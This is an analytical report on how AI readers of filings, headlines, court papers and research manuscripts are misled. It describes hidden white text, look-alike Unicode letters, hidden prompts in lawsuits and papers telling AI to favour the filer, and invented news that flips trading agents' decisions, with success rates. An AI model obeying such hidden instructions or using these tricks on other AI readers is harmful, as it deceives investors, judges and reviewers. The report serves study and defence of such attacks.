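For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a paragraph of bad news that fitted the rest of its annual report. One example is a company close to breaching a covenant, a condition attached to a loan. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to put in its place. The influence of the bad news in a document of length ℓ is

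Use(ℓ) = J(T, ℓ) − [J(N₁, ℓ) + … + J(N₅, ℓ)] / 5

where J is the model's judgement, such as its probability of recommending a sale. T is the document with the bad news, and N₁ to N₅ are the neutral versions.

Liu and Liu then lengthened the documents from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. The information about the company stayed the same, so the model had no good reason to give the bad news less weight. In a separate request, they asked the model what the document said about the matter.

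The main test model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, found the bad news in all twelve documents at every length. But in documents of 32,000 tokens or more, the news affected its judgement no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. The table gives the news's influence in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | At 2,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 3.2 | 0.4 |
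| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google's low-cost model) | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max (Alibaba's commercial model) | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The first three rows measure the effect on the recommendation to sell. The last row measures the effect on the stated probability that the company will default within a year, so its levels are not comparable with those in the other rows.

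The evidence of a decline for Qwen3.8-max is weak, because a drop from 6.1 to 3.2 points could easily be chance with only twelve companies (p = 0.199). When Liu and Liu varied the severity of the bad news, this model kept 88 percent of its range of responses in the longest documents, while the range of the 9-billion-parameter model shrank by a factor of 5.6. The smaller model still usually rated the worse of two problems as worse, but a near-default moved its judgement only slightly more than a trivial problem did. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These probably do better still, since the more capable models in the test kept using the bad news in longer documents, but the experiment can't show how much better.

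The result also held for bad news that companies had written themselves. Liu and Liu removed one disclosure from each of 20 real 10-Ks to test their most capable open-weight model. In short excerpts, removing one of the 16 clearly bad disclosures changed the model's judgement by 4.2 points on average. In the complete filings, removing a disclosure made no measurable difference, although the model answered questions about all 20 correctly.

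These results suggest that a company could weaken the effect of bad news more by adding text around it than by moving it within the document. In a long document, moving the bad news close to the final question did not restore its influence on the main test model. Even four copies of it in the longest documents had less than a third of the influence that one copy had in a short one. When Liu and Liu used other companies' risk disclosures as filler, the bad news's influence on Qwen3.8-max fell from 5.5 to 3.7 points at 2,000 tokens, and at 8,000 tokens the bad news made default seem less likely. Many risk-factor sections already surround a company's own problems with generic ones.

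Levy told Bloomberg Government that AI makes the SEC's push for shorter filings increasingly irrelevant. That is true for an investor who asks AI about a specific item, but a mid-sized model still seems to do worse with a longer filing when it has to form an overall judgement.

Investors can undo much of this by asking the model directly what a filing says about a particular matter. When Liu and Liu did this with their main test model and placed its answer just before the request for a judgement, the influence of the bad news at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points. They also tested a version of a common method that splits a filing into pieces, takes notes on each and decides from the notes. The bad news then had no influence at any length, because the model filled its limited notes with revenue and expenses from the start of each piece. Letting Qwen3.8-max reason for longer did not help at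 128,000 tokens, even though reasoning nearly eliminated position effects in the tests by Li and colleagues.

The direct question helps only if someone thinks to ask it. A standard checklist would cover covenants, lawsuits and lost customers, but not a problem that no other company has had.

### Filings written with AI

These experiments show what companies could exploit. To find out what they actually do, it helps to distinguish three practices: using ChatGPT to draft risk factors, labeling tables clearly so that software reads them correctly, and disclosing the loss of a customer where software is likely to miss it. All three can make a filing look written with machines in mind, but only the third is meant to mislead.

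Most of the large-scale evidence is about companies using AI to draft disclosures. Giulia Redigolo of the Spanish business school Esade and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University of Milan analysed more than five million sentences from US companies' risk factor sections between 2019 and 2024. According to Esade's *When AI writes risk*, AI-generated sentences rose by 38 percent after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised and less specific to the company. After filings with more AI text, trading volume was lower, prices reacted less, and new information took longer to affect prices.

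The 38 percent figure needs care because a percentage rise requires a starting number above zero. The researchers' method must therefore have flagged sentences from before ChatGPT existed, and people probably wrote most of those. The link with price reactions has another possible explanation. A company with no new risks has little to write about, so it may leave the drafting to AI, and investors would hardly react to its filing whoever wrote it.

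*More Than Human* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI-generated text makes corporate disclosure more informative. It links such text to larger share price reactions to earnings releases, narrower gaps between bid and offer prices, and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. It uses instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation, to argue that the AI text makes the difference. Both findings could be true if AI explains quarterly results well but removes the details that make a risk factor useful.

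Neither study shows that companies use AI to deceive. *More Than Human* finds that managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' views tend to use less AI-generated text. AI drafting was also still modest in 2024, when generative AI accounted for at most 4.5 percent of new disclosure text, according to an estimate cited in CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*.

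### Filings that AI reads well

Companies can now get plenty of advice on writing for LLMs. *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), by the filing-services company DFIN, recommends clear headings, accurate data tags and one name for each measure throughout. It also suggests writing "50% more than" instead of "significantly more than" and warns against promotional language. Everything PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) and the British reporting agency Design Portfolio's *Machine-readable reporting in 2026* give similar advice. These articles show that there is a market for such advice, but not that companies follow it or that it works.

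Most of the advice would also help a human reader. If a report uses two names for the same profit measure, a model or an analyst may treat them as two measures. A machine-friendly report can also keep investors away from worse sources. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) describes a study in which annual reports published as web pages had more influence on LLMs' answers than those published as PDFs. It warns that LLMs may otherwise rely on Reddit or Wikipedia. Moving a report from a PDF to a web page makes the company's own figures easier to find without deceiving anyone.

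A company could also use this knowledge less honestly, by giving its good news precise numbers and a clear heading while leaving its bad news vague and scattered over several notes. DFIN advises companies to cut repeated statements so that AI doesn't count them twice, but a company could instead repeat the statements it wants counted twice. None of the evidence here shows a company doing either, and both would be hard to distinguish from ordinary uneven writing.

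### Buried facts, cheerful wording and silence

Bloomberg Government made the most direct allegation of deliberate deception in May 2026, when it reported that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay unwelcome information. The article names no company and quotes no filing. Its main illustration, Levy's exercise, shows that reordering can work on some models, but not that any company has tried it. The article also gives reasons to think that burying facts has become harder. Wesley Gray, who runs the investment firm Alpha Architect, says that "now everyone has a supercomputer" to dig them out.

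Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University looked for signs of such behaviour in the wording of 108 MD&A sections from 27 leading US companies between 2021 and 2024. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability that summarised her June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, the tone grew steadily more positive even when results got worse. Words such as "growth" and "resilient" became more common, while "might" and "could" became rarer. The most positive reports often came from the companies with the worst results.

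Bar-Hava calls this a strategy to influence algorithms. Her numbers fit that explanation, but they would look the same if managers with poor results were trying to reassure human shareholders. Separating the two explanations requires comparing companies that have many machine readers with companies that have few, as Cao and colleagues did. The account of Bar-Hava's study includes no such comparison. The sample is also only 27 companies, so a few struggling firms with optimistic executives could account for much of the pattern.

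Companies can also respond to AI by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines management forecasts, which are managers' voluntary predictions of earnings and other results. Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has presented the paper, which has a more convincing design than Bar-Hava's.

The paper starts with a model in which a manager knows the company's value, v, and either discloses it truthfully or stays silent. A person reading for the investor sometimes misses a disclosure. AI never misses one, but when the company is silent it invents a value from the same range as the real ones, and the investor can't tell the difference. Managers disclose only values above some threshold, τ. When AI reports a value v above the threshold, the investor therefore pays

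P(v) = F(τ) · L + (1 − F(τ)) · v

where F(τ) is the share of companies below the threshold and L is their average value. Investors discount good news because some of it may be invented, and some silent companies benefit from good news that AI made up. Both effects make silence more attractive.

Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and people miss one disclosure in five. With only human readers, companies worth less than 0.31 stay silent. The threshold rises to 0.39 if AI does half the reading and to 0.50 if it does all of it. With only AI readers, a company worth 0.50 gets an average price of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.375 if it discloses. It also gets 0.375 on average if it stays silent, so its manager has no reason to prefer either choice.

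The study asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. For the 50 companies that had issued no forecast, ChatGPT invented one in 61.5 percent of its answers. It gave no forecast in 23.3 percent of its answers about the other 50, which had issued them.

To test whether companies responded, the study compared two groups of companies before and after ChatGPT's launch, using forecasts from 2021 to 2023. One group had at least one analyst with technical skills or a technical degree, and the other had none. The study assumes that such analysts are more likely to use AI. The groups' trends did not differ before the launch, but afterwards companies with a technical analyst became less likely to issue forecasts, by 19.8 percent of the average rate. The drop was larger for companies with foreign operations, whose complexity gives AI more material to misread.

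The weakest part of this evidence is the measure of AI use. In a survey the paper cites to support it, 46 percent of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40 percent of those with business, economics or communication degrees. The analysts' backgrounds may therefore reflect the companies they cover more than the software they use. Technology companies probably attract more technical analysts, and ChatGPT's launch made those companies' future harder to predict. That is a reason to stop issuing forecasts even if no investor uses AI. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out such explanations.

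The data also end in 2023, when many people used versions of ChatGPT that couldn't access current filings. In the model, companies disclose more when AI makes up less information. If tools that search company filings make up fewer forecasts than ChatGPT 3.5 did, companies now have less to gain from withholding information.

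## Hidden text in headlines, court filings and research papers

Hidden text gives software different words from the ones people see, whereas a company that softens its wording or buries a fact still gives both the same words. It works because people read the page that a browser or PDF viewer draws from a file, while most machine readers take their text straight from the file.

### The picture and the file

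The file contains characters and markup. Each character has a number in Unicode, the international standard for the letters and symbols of nearly every writing system. Markup specifies how to display the characters, including their size, colour and position. A writer can use either to make the displayed text differ from the text in the file.

Changing the characters in a text usually takes information away from software. The Cyrillic look-alike of the Latin "a" is number 1072 in Unicode rather than 97, so swapping that one letter can hide a company's name from a search. In *Bad Characters* (2022), the computer scientist Nicholas Boucher and colleagues sorted such tricks into four kinds: invisible characters that take up no space, look-alikes, characters that reorder text by reversing its direction, and control codes that delete a letter on screen but leave it in the file. A single change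 could noticeably worsen the output of language software, and three changes broke most of the models they tested.

Changing the markup usually gives software extra text to read. In May 2026 the courts of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais used CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) to warn their judges about the common methods. A writer can set text in the background colour or in tiny type, make it transparent, or place it under something else. File properties and comments can also hold text that never appears on the page. Optical character recognition, which reads an image of the page, misses most of this text because white letters on a white background don't show up in the image.

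### One altered day in 14 months

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured how much such tricks could cost a trader. They built a program that uses two signals to trade ten large US stocks, including Nvidia and Tesla.

The first signal comes from a neural network that forecasts the next day's price from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volume. If P is today's price and P̂ is the forecast, the signal is

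Δ = (P̂ − P) / P

For the second signal, a language model decides which company each headline is about and gives the headline a sentiment score between −1 and 1. The program averages a stock's scores for the day, then averages the last seven days to get s̄. It combines the two signals as

Σ = w₁Δ + w₂s̄

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If Σ is above a set threshold, the program buys the stock. If Σ is equally far below zero, the program bets on a fall, and otherwise it holds cash.

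In a simulation that started with $1 million and ran from February 2024 to April 2025, trading on the price forecast alone earned 7.9 percent. Adding headline sentiment from FinBERT, the financial version of BERT, raised the return to 19.2 percent.

The imagined attacker has no access to the program but knows one of the ten stocks it trades and can alter headlines about that stock on a single day. Rizvani and colleagues simulated about 8,000 attacks, trying each stock on each day, once with look-alike letters in the company's name and once with hidden text.

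When the headlines contained look-alike letters, FinBERT failed to match 99.1 percent of them to the right stock, and the program then traded without that day's news about the company. The 99.1 percent figure slightly overstates the effect, because FinBERT had matched only 90 percent of the original headlines.

The hidden text, which a browser would not display, was a few words about losses and job cuts. It reversed the sentiment of 65.6 percent of headlines. On 1 August 2024, for example, it lowered the average score of the nine headlines about Nvidia from 0.50 to −0.89. Because the program averages scores over seven days, that one day lowered its score for Nvidia by 0.20 for a week.

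FinBERT correctly read the hidden words as negative, since they described losses and job cuts. The mistake happened earlier, when the program passed along words that no human reader of the headline would see. A more capable model would also misjudge the headline if it received only the extracted text, with nothing to mark which words were hidden.

### What the attack cost

Look-alike letters lowered the 14-month return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or about $36,700 on the original $1 million. Hidden text lowered it by 3.18 points. The worst day for both methods was 28 February 2024, when altering Tesla's headlines lowered the return by 17.7 points, to 1.5 percent. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in annual returns, but the figures cover all 14 months.

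One day can matter this much because a wrong trade changes how much cash the program has for later trades, through the end of the simulation. These effects can also help the victim. When the attacker put look-alike letters in Nvidia's headlines on 29 February, a day after the worst case, the return rose by 4.58 points. Nearly a quarter of the hidden-text attacks did not reduce the return.

The average loss is surprisingly large. Misreading one stock's headlines on one day removed about a third of the 11.3 points that headline sentiment added to the return over 14 months and ten stocks. Effects on later trades explain why the changes are big, but not why they are mostly losses, since reshuffling those trades should help about as often as it hurts. The original run may have been lucky, so that almost any disturbance would have lowered its return. Making harmless changes on random days would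 show how much of the loss comes from the deception itself. Until that test is done, the error rates are more reliable evidence than the dollar amounts.

A victim could easily miss an attack like this. The program keeps running and still earns about 15.5 percent on average, which looks decent. The owner could discover the missing profit only by rerunning the same period with the original headlines, and would have no particular reason to. Watching for trades the model is unsure about wouldn't help much either, because several models became more confident after reading the hidden text.

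### Other models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. The table shows seven of the ten, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Original headlines matched to the right stock | Matched with look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| OpenAI o3 Pro | 95.0 | 46.4 | 86.4 |
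| OpenAI GPT-4o | 94.9 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3 | 12.1 | 86.0 |
| FinGPT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 84.0 |
| FinBERT | 90.0 | 0.9 | 65.6 |

The researchers attribute o3's resistance to its reasoning, which let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, did much worse on both tests. All these models are more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how the best current ones would do.

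A trader might reasonably keep the more vulnerable model. Without an attack, the program earned 19.2 percent with FinBERT and 16.8 percent with o3. A day of look-alike letters cost the FinBERT version 3.7 points on average and changed the o3 version's return by about 0.5 points. If p is the chance of one such attack in 14 months, o3 is the better choice only when

16.8 − 0.5p > 19.2 − 3.7p

which means that p must be above 0.75. Few traders would expect to be attacked with that probability. It makes more sense to keep FinBERT and convert look-alike letters back before it reads them, which took the researchers' own filter less than a tenth of a second per headline.

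### Who could alter a headline?

Rizvani and colleagues suggest three ways an altered headline could reach a trading program. Someone could write it that way originally, tamper with it on its way from the publisher, or change it inside a data vendor such as Refinitiv, which they consider very unlikely.

They also surveyed 27 finance professionals, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds, in September 2025. Sixteen said that data vendors prepare the news their models use, so manipulated text would reach the most traders through vendors, although this is the least likely route. The researchers don't know whether vendors remove hidden text and look-alike letters.

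Traders who collect news from websites themselves are more exposed. Of four popular tools for extracting text from web pages, three passed on hidden text and none converted look-alike letters. Ten of the 27 professionals said an in-house team prepares their news, though the survey does not show how many of those teams use such tools.

Nineteen of the 27 professionals surveyed said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading is at least somewhat common in their industry. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade. But that question covered every kind of manipulated news, including readable lies, so the answers don't show that these professionals worry about hidden text. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and only a third of those invited replied.

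The attacker's motive is another weak point. Nobody in the simulation profits from the victim's loss, and the attacker can't tell in advance whether a given day's attack will cause one. Someone able to change a headline at a major news agency could probably make more money with a visible false story, but editors and rival traders are less likely to notice and correct a hidden change. A company that writes its own press releases is the most plausible attacker, because it doesn't need to break into anything.

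### Hidden instructions in court

Lawyers and litigants have already tried hidden text on real readers. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, which appears to be the first US ruling on the practice.

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court, where he was suing a weight-loss surgery provider. In the motion he hid a passage instructing AI models to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the passage was in white three-point type.

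Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual blank areas while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff responded by hiding more messages, including one on the morning of the hearing that linked to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI and that the later messages were a joke.

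On 6 August Spader took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The plaintiff can continue his case, but he has to bring every document to the clerk's office on paper.

Berman reports that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction affected no ruling. Spader still punished the attempt, which he compared to a private message to the judge that the other side can't answer. He wrote that a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote."

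Spader found no US precedent and relied partly on a Brazilian ruling, which he translated with Google's Gemini. In that ruling, on 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, punished two lawyers over white text in a statement of claim. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the text instructed any AI tool to write a superficial defence and not challenge the supporting documents. The lawyers had to pay 10 percent of the value of the claim. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* puts the claim at about R$842,500, which makes the penalty roughly R$84,250.

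The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) describes this as an attempt to influence the court's own AI system, Galileu. But a judge doesn't draft the defence, so the opposing lawyers' software was the more likely target. Investors face the same problem when they use AI to summarise a document from a company whose interests differ from theirs.

Brazil's courts have since reported many more attempts. In July a labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden instruction, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). The Supreme Court dealt with its first case in September. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed his "anguish."

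Days later Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the court's technical staff found a concealed command in the lawyer's petition. The lawyer denied inserting it and said a colleague had given him the finished document. If he was telling the truth, hidden text can deceive the person who signs a document as well as the software that reads it.

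Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026) reports that by November the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The court's AI computers were already screening for prompt injection by August, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026).

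Courts learn only about the attempts they catch, so these cases can't show how often hidden instructions succeed. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), from the CNJ, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, warns that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. Spader might never have noticed the white text if he hadn't been reading on paper.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

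Researchers tried the same trick on peer review, in which other experts judge whether a paper deserves publication. Some reviewers now use LLMs to write or draft their reviews, and in 2025 readers found papers on the preprint site arXiv containing hidden instructions for these models.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorted the hidden prompts by the instructions they contained. Ten papers contained only an instruction to write a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. Others had more detailed instructions, including which strengths the review should emphasise. Most of the short prompts used nearly identical wording, so the authors probably copied them from each other or a common source.

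*ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025) describes a test of hidden prompts in 26 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. Carefully written prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial LLMs. They could also insert chosen phrases or stop a model from producing a proper review.

That doesn't show that the cruder commands in the real papers worked, or that any of those papers was accepted because of them. A hidden prompt has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper personally. Even if a reviewer uses an LLM, the model might have produced a favourable review without the prompt. To prove that the prompt made the difference, someone would have to run the same model on the paper with and without it.

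ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, responded in 2025 by declaring that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Like Spader, its organisers treated the attempt as misconduct even if it failed.

### Could it happen in a securities filing?

Boucher and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search software would miss it. Rizvani and colleagues repeated the suggestion four years later, still as a hypothesis. The documented cases of hidden instructions come from litigants, lawyers and academics, and none involves a securities filing.

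A company has a stronger financial motive than most of these people, but it also takes a bigger risk. Its filings stay on EDGAR under its own name, where anyone can download the code and look for hidden text years later, whereas a social media post or a website can disappear before anyone checks it.

Text that a browser doesn't display can have an ordinary purpose. SEC filings, for example, include some tagged data, such as the company's identification number, in a block that never appears on screen. To find out whether any company has hidden an instruction, someone would have to compare the displayed page with the underlying text across many filings, set aside the ordinary tags and read what was left.

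## False and slanted news fed to trading agents

People and software read the same words in a false news story, so comparing the displayed page with its underlying text would not expose it. The story also contains no command that could conflict with the operator's instructions, so it only has to be believable.

Whether an agent can check a false story depends on what the story claims. If it invents price indicators that show a rising trend, the agent's own market data may contradict them. But market data can't confirm that police arrested someone last night, and a fake report of an arrest would look just like the first genuine one.

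### Ten thousand simulated decisions

Wang and Saxena measured how much more easily a false claim misleads an agent than an instruction does. Their GPT-4o-mini agent made about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil. They recorded the agent's decisions with ordinary news, then added one more piece of text and asked again.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the inserted text changes the agent's decision. For a text A and a given stock, it is

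ASR = (1/R) · Σ 1[π_r(m, x + A) ≠ π₀(m, x)]

Here m is the market data, x is the ordinary news and R is the number of runs. π₀ is the decision without the inserted text, and π_r is the decision in run r with that text. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. The main test used ten runs, so a text that changed the decision in seven of them scored 70 percent.

Any change in the action or the number of shares counts as a success, even if the agent bought when the attacker wanted it to sell. In 95 percent of the successes, the action changed, for example from holding to selling. Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times with no inserted text, and its decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

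They tried five ways of corrupting the information:

| Method | What the inserted text contains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | One concrete event that never happened | 79% |
| Structured-signal poisoning | An invented set of price indicators | 65% |
| Coordinated multi-source manipulation | The same conclusion credited to several sources | 62% |
| Selective evidence | A few indicators chosen to support one conclusion | 53% |
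| Sentiment narrative | A vague claim that opinion has turned | 51% |

The average rate for false information was 62 percent, compared with 14 percent for inserted instructions. The instructions either claimed false authority or were meant to make the model ignore its rules or misuse its tools. The agent has no tools, so the last kind couldn't work as intended. Without it, the average for instructions rises to 16 percent, about a quarter of the rate for false information.

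The two groups overlap slightly, because the selective-evidence texts also told the agent to base its decision only on the chosen indicators. The 62 percent comes from 25 texts tried on 15 stocks on a single trading day. The number of runs makes this evidence look broader than it is, because Wang and Saxena set the model's randomness close to zero, so the ten runs of each combination are nearly identical.

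The study didn't test whether harmless extra text would change decisions too, but another of its experiments makes this unlikely to explain much. When the agent was given a false story about one company and asked about a different one, it changed only 7 percent of its decisions. The agent took into account which company a story was about but had no way to verify the story.

### Which agents and which stories

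Success rates varied more between companies than between the five methods, ranging from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. Much of the difference between companies seems to come from what the agent was already planning to do.

Invented indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy. They could supply a reason to trade when the real indicators gave no clear one, but rarely changed the decision when the real indicators already supported a purchase. Invented events changed decisions in both situations, at rates of 69 and 100 percent. Two of them, an arrest and a resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

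In a smaller test, the attack's success rate fell from 58 percent when the agent owned no shares to zero when it owned some. The agent already planned to sell every holding, whether at a profit or a loss, so the false news had no decision to change. The result doesn't show that owning shares protects an agent. A real investor's agent would keep some of its shares, and a false report could make it sell them.

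Inserted news also changed more decisions when Wang and Saxena told the agent to trade aggressively (70 percent across five stocks) than when they told it to be conservative (28 percent). The false news changed none of the conservative agent's decisions on the three stocks it had planned to hold, but it still changed 70 percent of decisions on the two it had planned to buy.

In a separate test of 22 invented events, rumours of export controls changed 87 percent of decisions, while general pessimism about a stock changed 22 percent. Good news usually worked better than the matching bad news. A false report that earnings had beaten forecasts succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a false report that they had missed. Most of the agents had no shares to sell, so after bad news they often did nothing, as they had already planned to.

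When a decision changed, the new action matched the direction of the false news 87 percent of the time, so an attacker would usually have got the trade they wanted. For vague stories about sentiment the figure was only 52 percent, so those stories changed the agent's decisions without really controlling their direction.

### Named sources and urgent wording

Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of a false report that a chief executive had been arrested. The original report changed the agent's decision every time, but removing the named source or the urgent wording cut its success rate to zero. Describing stories as unconfirmed reduced their success by 60 to 80 percent. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence.

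The fall to zero is striking, but it comes from five runs of each version of one claim about one stock. One of the phrases that Wang and Saxena treated as a source also mentioned a trading halt, so removing it changed the report's information as well as its tone. An exchange that halts trading in a share has treated the news as serious, and an agent could reasonably react less without that detail. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. Wording clearly mattered in this case, but the experiment is too small to show how often it matters as much.

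Wang and Saxena surrounded the strongest false claim with up to 240 other headlines, and it still succeeded every time. But the other headlines were general market news, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none of them disputed the claim.

In a real market, a company might deny an arrest within minutes, and other outlets would report the denial. Wang and Saxena leave testing the effect of such denials to future work. Their success rates therefore apply to an agent that reads the lie but no rebuttal. That is realistic for the first minutes after a post, but much less so for an agent that trades once a day.

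### Larger models and labelled fakes

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest texts on five stocks to see whether better models resist false news. The table gives the success rates in percent. The average counts invented events twice because two of the five texts reported invented events.

| Model | Invented event | Vague sentiment | Invented indicators | False agreement between sources | Average |
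|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 53 | 20 | 53 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 45 |

GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. Because GPT-5's average is no better than GPT-4o's, Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is not a defence. But invented events, the hardest claims to check, misled GPT-5 less than half as often as GPT-4o. The false story of an arrest did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks in which it had no position, but it did in 33 to 100 percent of trials for the three it already owned.

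Some of GPT-5's changed decisions may not have been caused by the false text. Its randomness setting is fixed, so Wang and Saxena took the majority of three runs as its normal decision. They report the check with no inserted text only for GPT-4o-mini. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50 to 96 percent of the time. A model that varies that much would sometimes change its decision by chance, which would look like a successful attack.

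Most of these experiments, including the one with GPT-5, labelled the inserted text as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. Wang and Saxena therefore tested 12 of their most effective texts both as labelled items at the end of the feed and as ordinary headlines at the top.

| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
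| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune only when the fake item was labelled as fake. The item's position changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-5's 45 percent and the 62 percent in the main test could both be higher for unlabelled news.

Wang and Saxena chose mostly small, cheap models because a slow model would miss the brief period in which news is worth trading on. That makes sense for someone who trades within seconds, but Robinhood's customers often have no reason to hurry and can now use much stronger models. So these experiments don't show how easily false news would mislead those customers' agents.

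### Attackers with different powers

Other studies gave their attackers different powers, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used slanted news rather than wholly invented events. Its program makes small changes to genuine articles, such as altering a figure or the reason for a price move, and discards versions that a detector would easily flag. It tracks which kinds of change affect the agent's decisions and uses those more often. It can also alter part of the agent's prompt, for example to make the agent overconfident, but an attacker with only a social media account couldn't change the prompt.

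The attacker in Yan, Mei and colleagues' *TradeTrap* (2025) has even more access. The attacker can feed the agent false news, fake the results of its tools, rewrite its prompt or tamper with its record of what it owns. All but the first of these attacks require access to the operator's system. According to Ren and colleagues, the false memories in *TradeTrap* persisted from one trading session to the next.

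Two studies tested attacks on teams of trading agents. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a team of agents acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. It tested an outsider who plants text in news and Reddit posts, and an insider who can change what one agent is told. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sent strongly negative fake posts about Apple to a team's social media analyst. The attacker in this study can only post, but the researchers fixed the share of fake posts among those the analyst read. A real attacker would have to get enough posts into the feed to reach that share.

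| Study | What the attacker can do | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Post text in public | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Add slanted news daily, learn from the agent's reactions and alter part of its prompt | Any change of decision | 27% |
| Na and colleagues, outsider | Corrupt 10% of the news or posts | The trade the attacker wanted | 19–30% |
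| Na and colleagues, insider | Change what one agent is told | The trade the attacker wanted | 14–99% |
| Sua and colleagues | Supply 15–75% of the posts the agent reads | No success rate | Monthly return 0.6–4.4 points lower |
| Yan and colleagues, false news only | Replace news about selected stocks | No success rate | Monthly return 5.3% instead of 11.6% |

Na and colleagues tested a team of trading agents running on GPT-4.1, using market data from early 2026 for Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks. Invented news articles succeeded on 19 to 22 percent of the days when the team would otherwise have made a different decision, while instructions added to real Reddit posts succeeded on 24 to 30 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction from Wang and Saxena's result, in which false news worked better than instructions.

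Na and colleagues' stricter definition of success explains little of this. If 87 percent of the changes in Wang and Saxena's main test had also been in the direction the attacker wanted, their success rate would fall only from 62 percent to about 54. The set-up probably matters more, because Na and colleagues' news analyst read nine genuine articles for every fake one, and other agents then reviewed its report. Their false news and their instructions also reached different analysts, so any difference between the two attacks may partly reflect which analyst was targeted.

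The safest conclusion is therefore that crude instructions fail against a single agent with a clear trading goal. The two studies together don't show that false news always works better.

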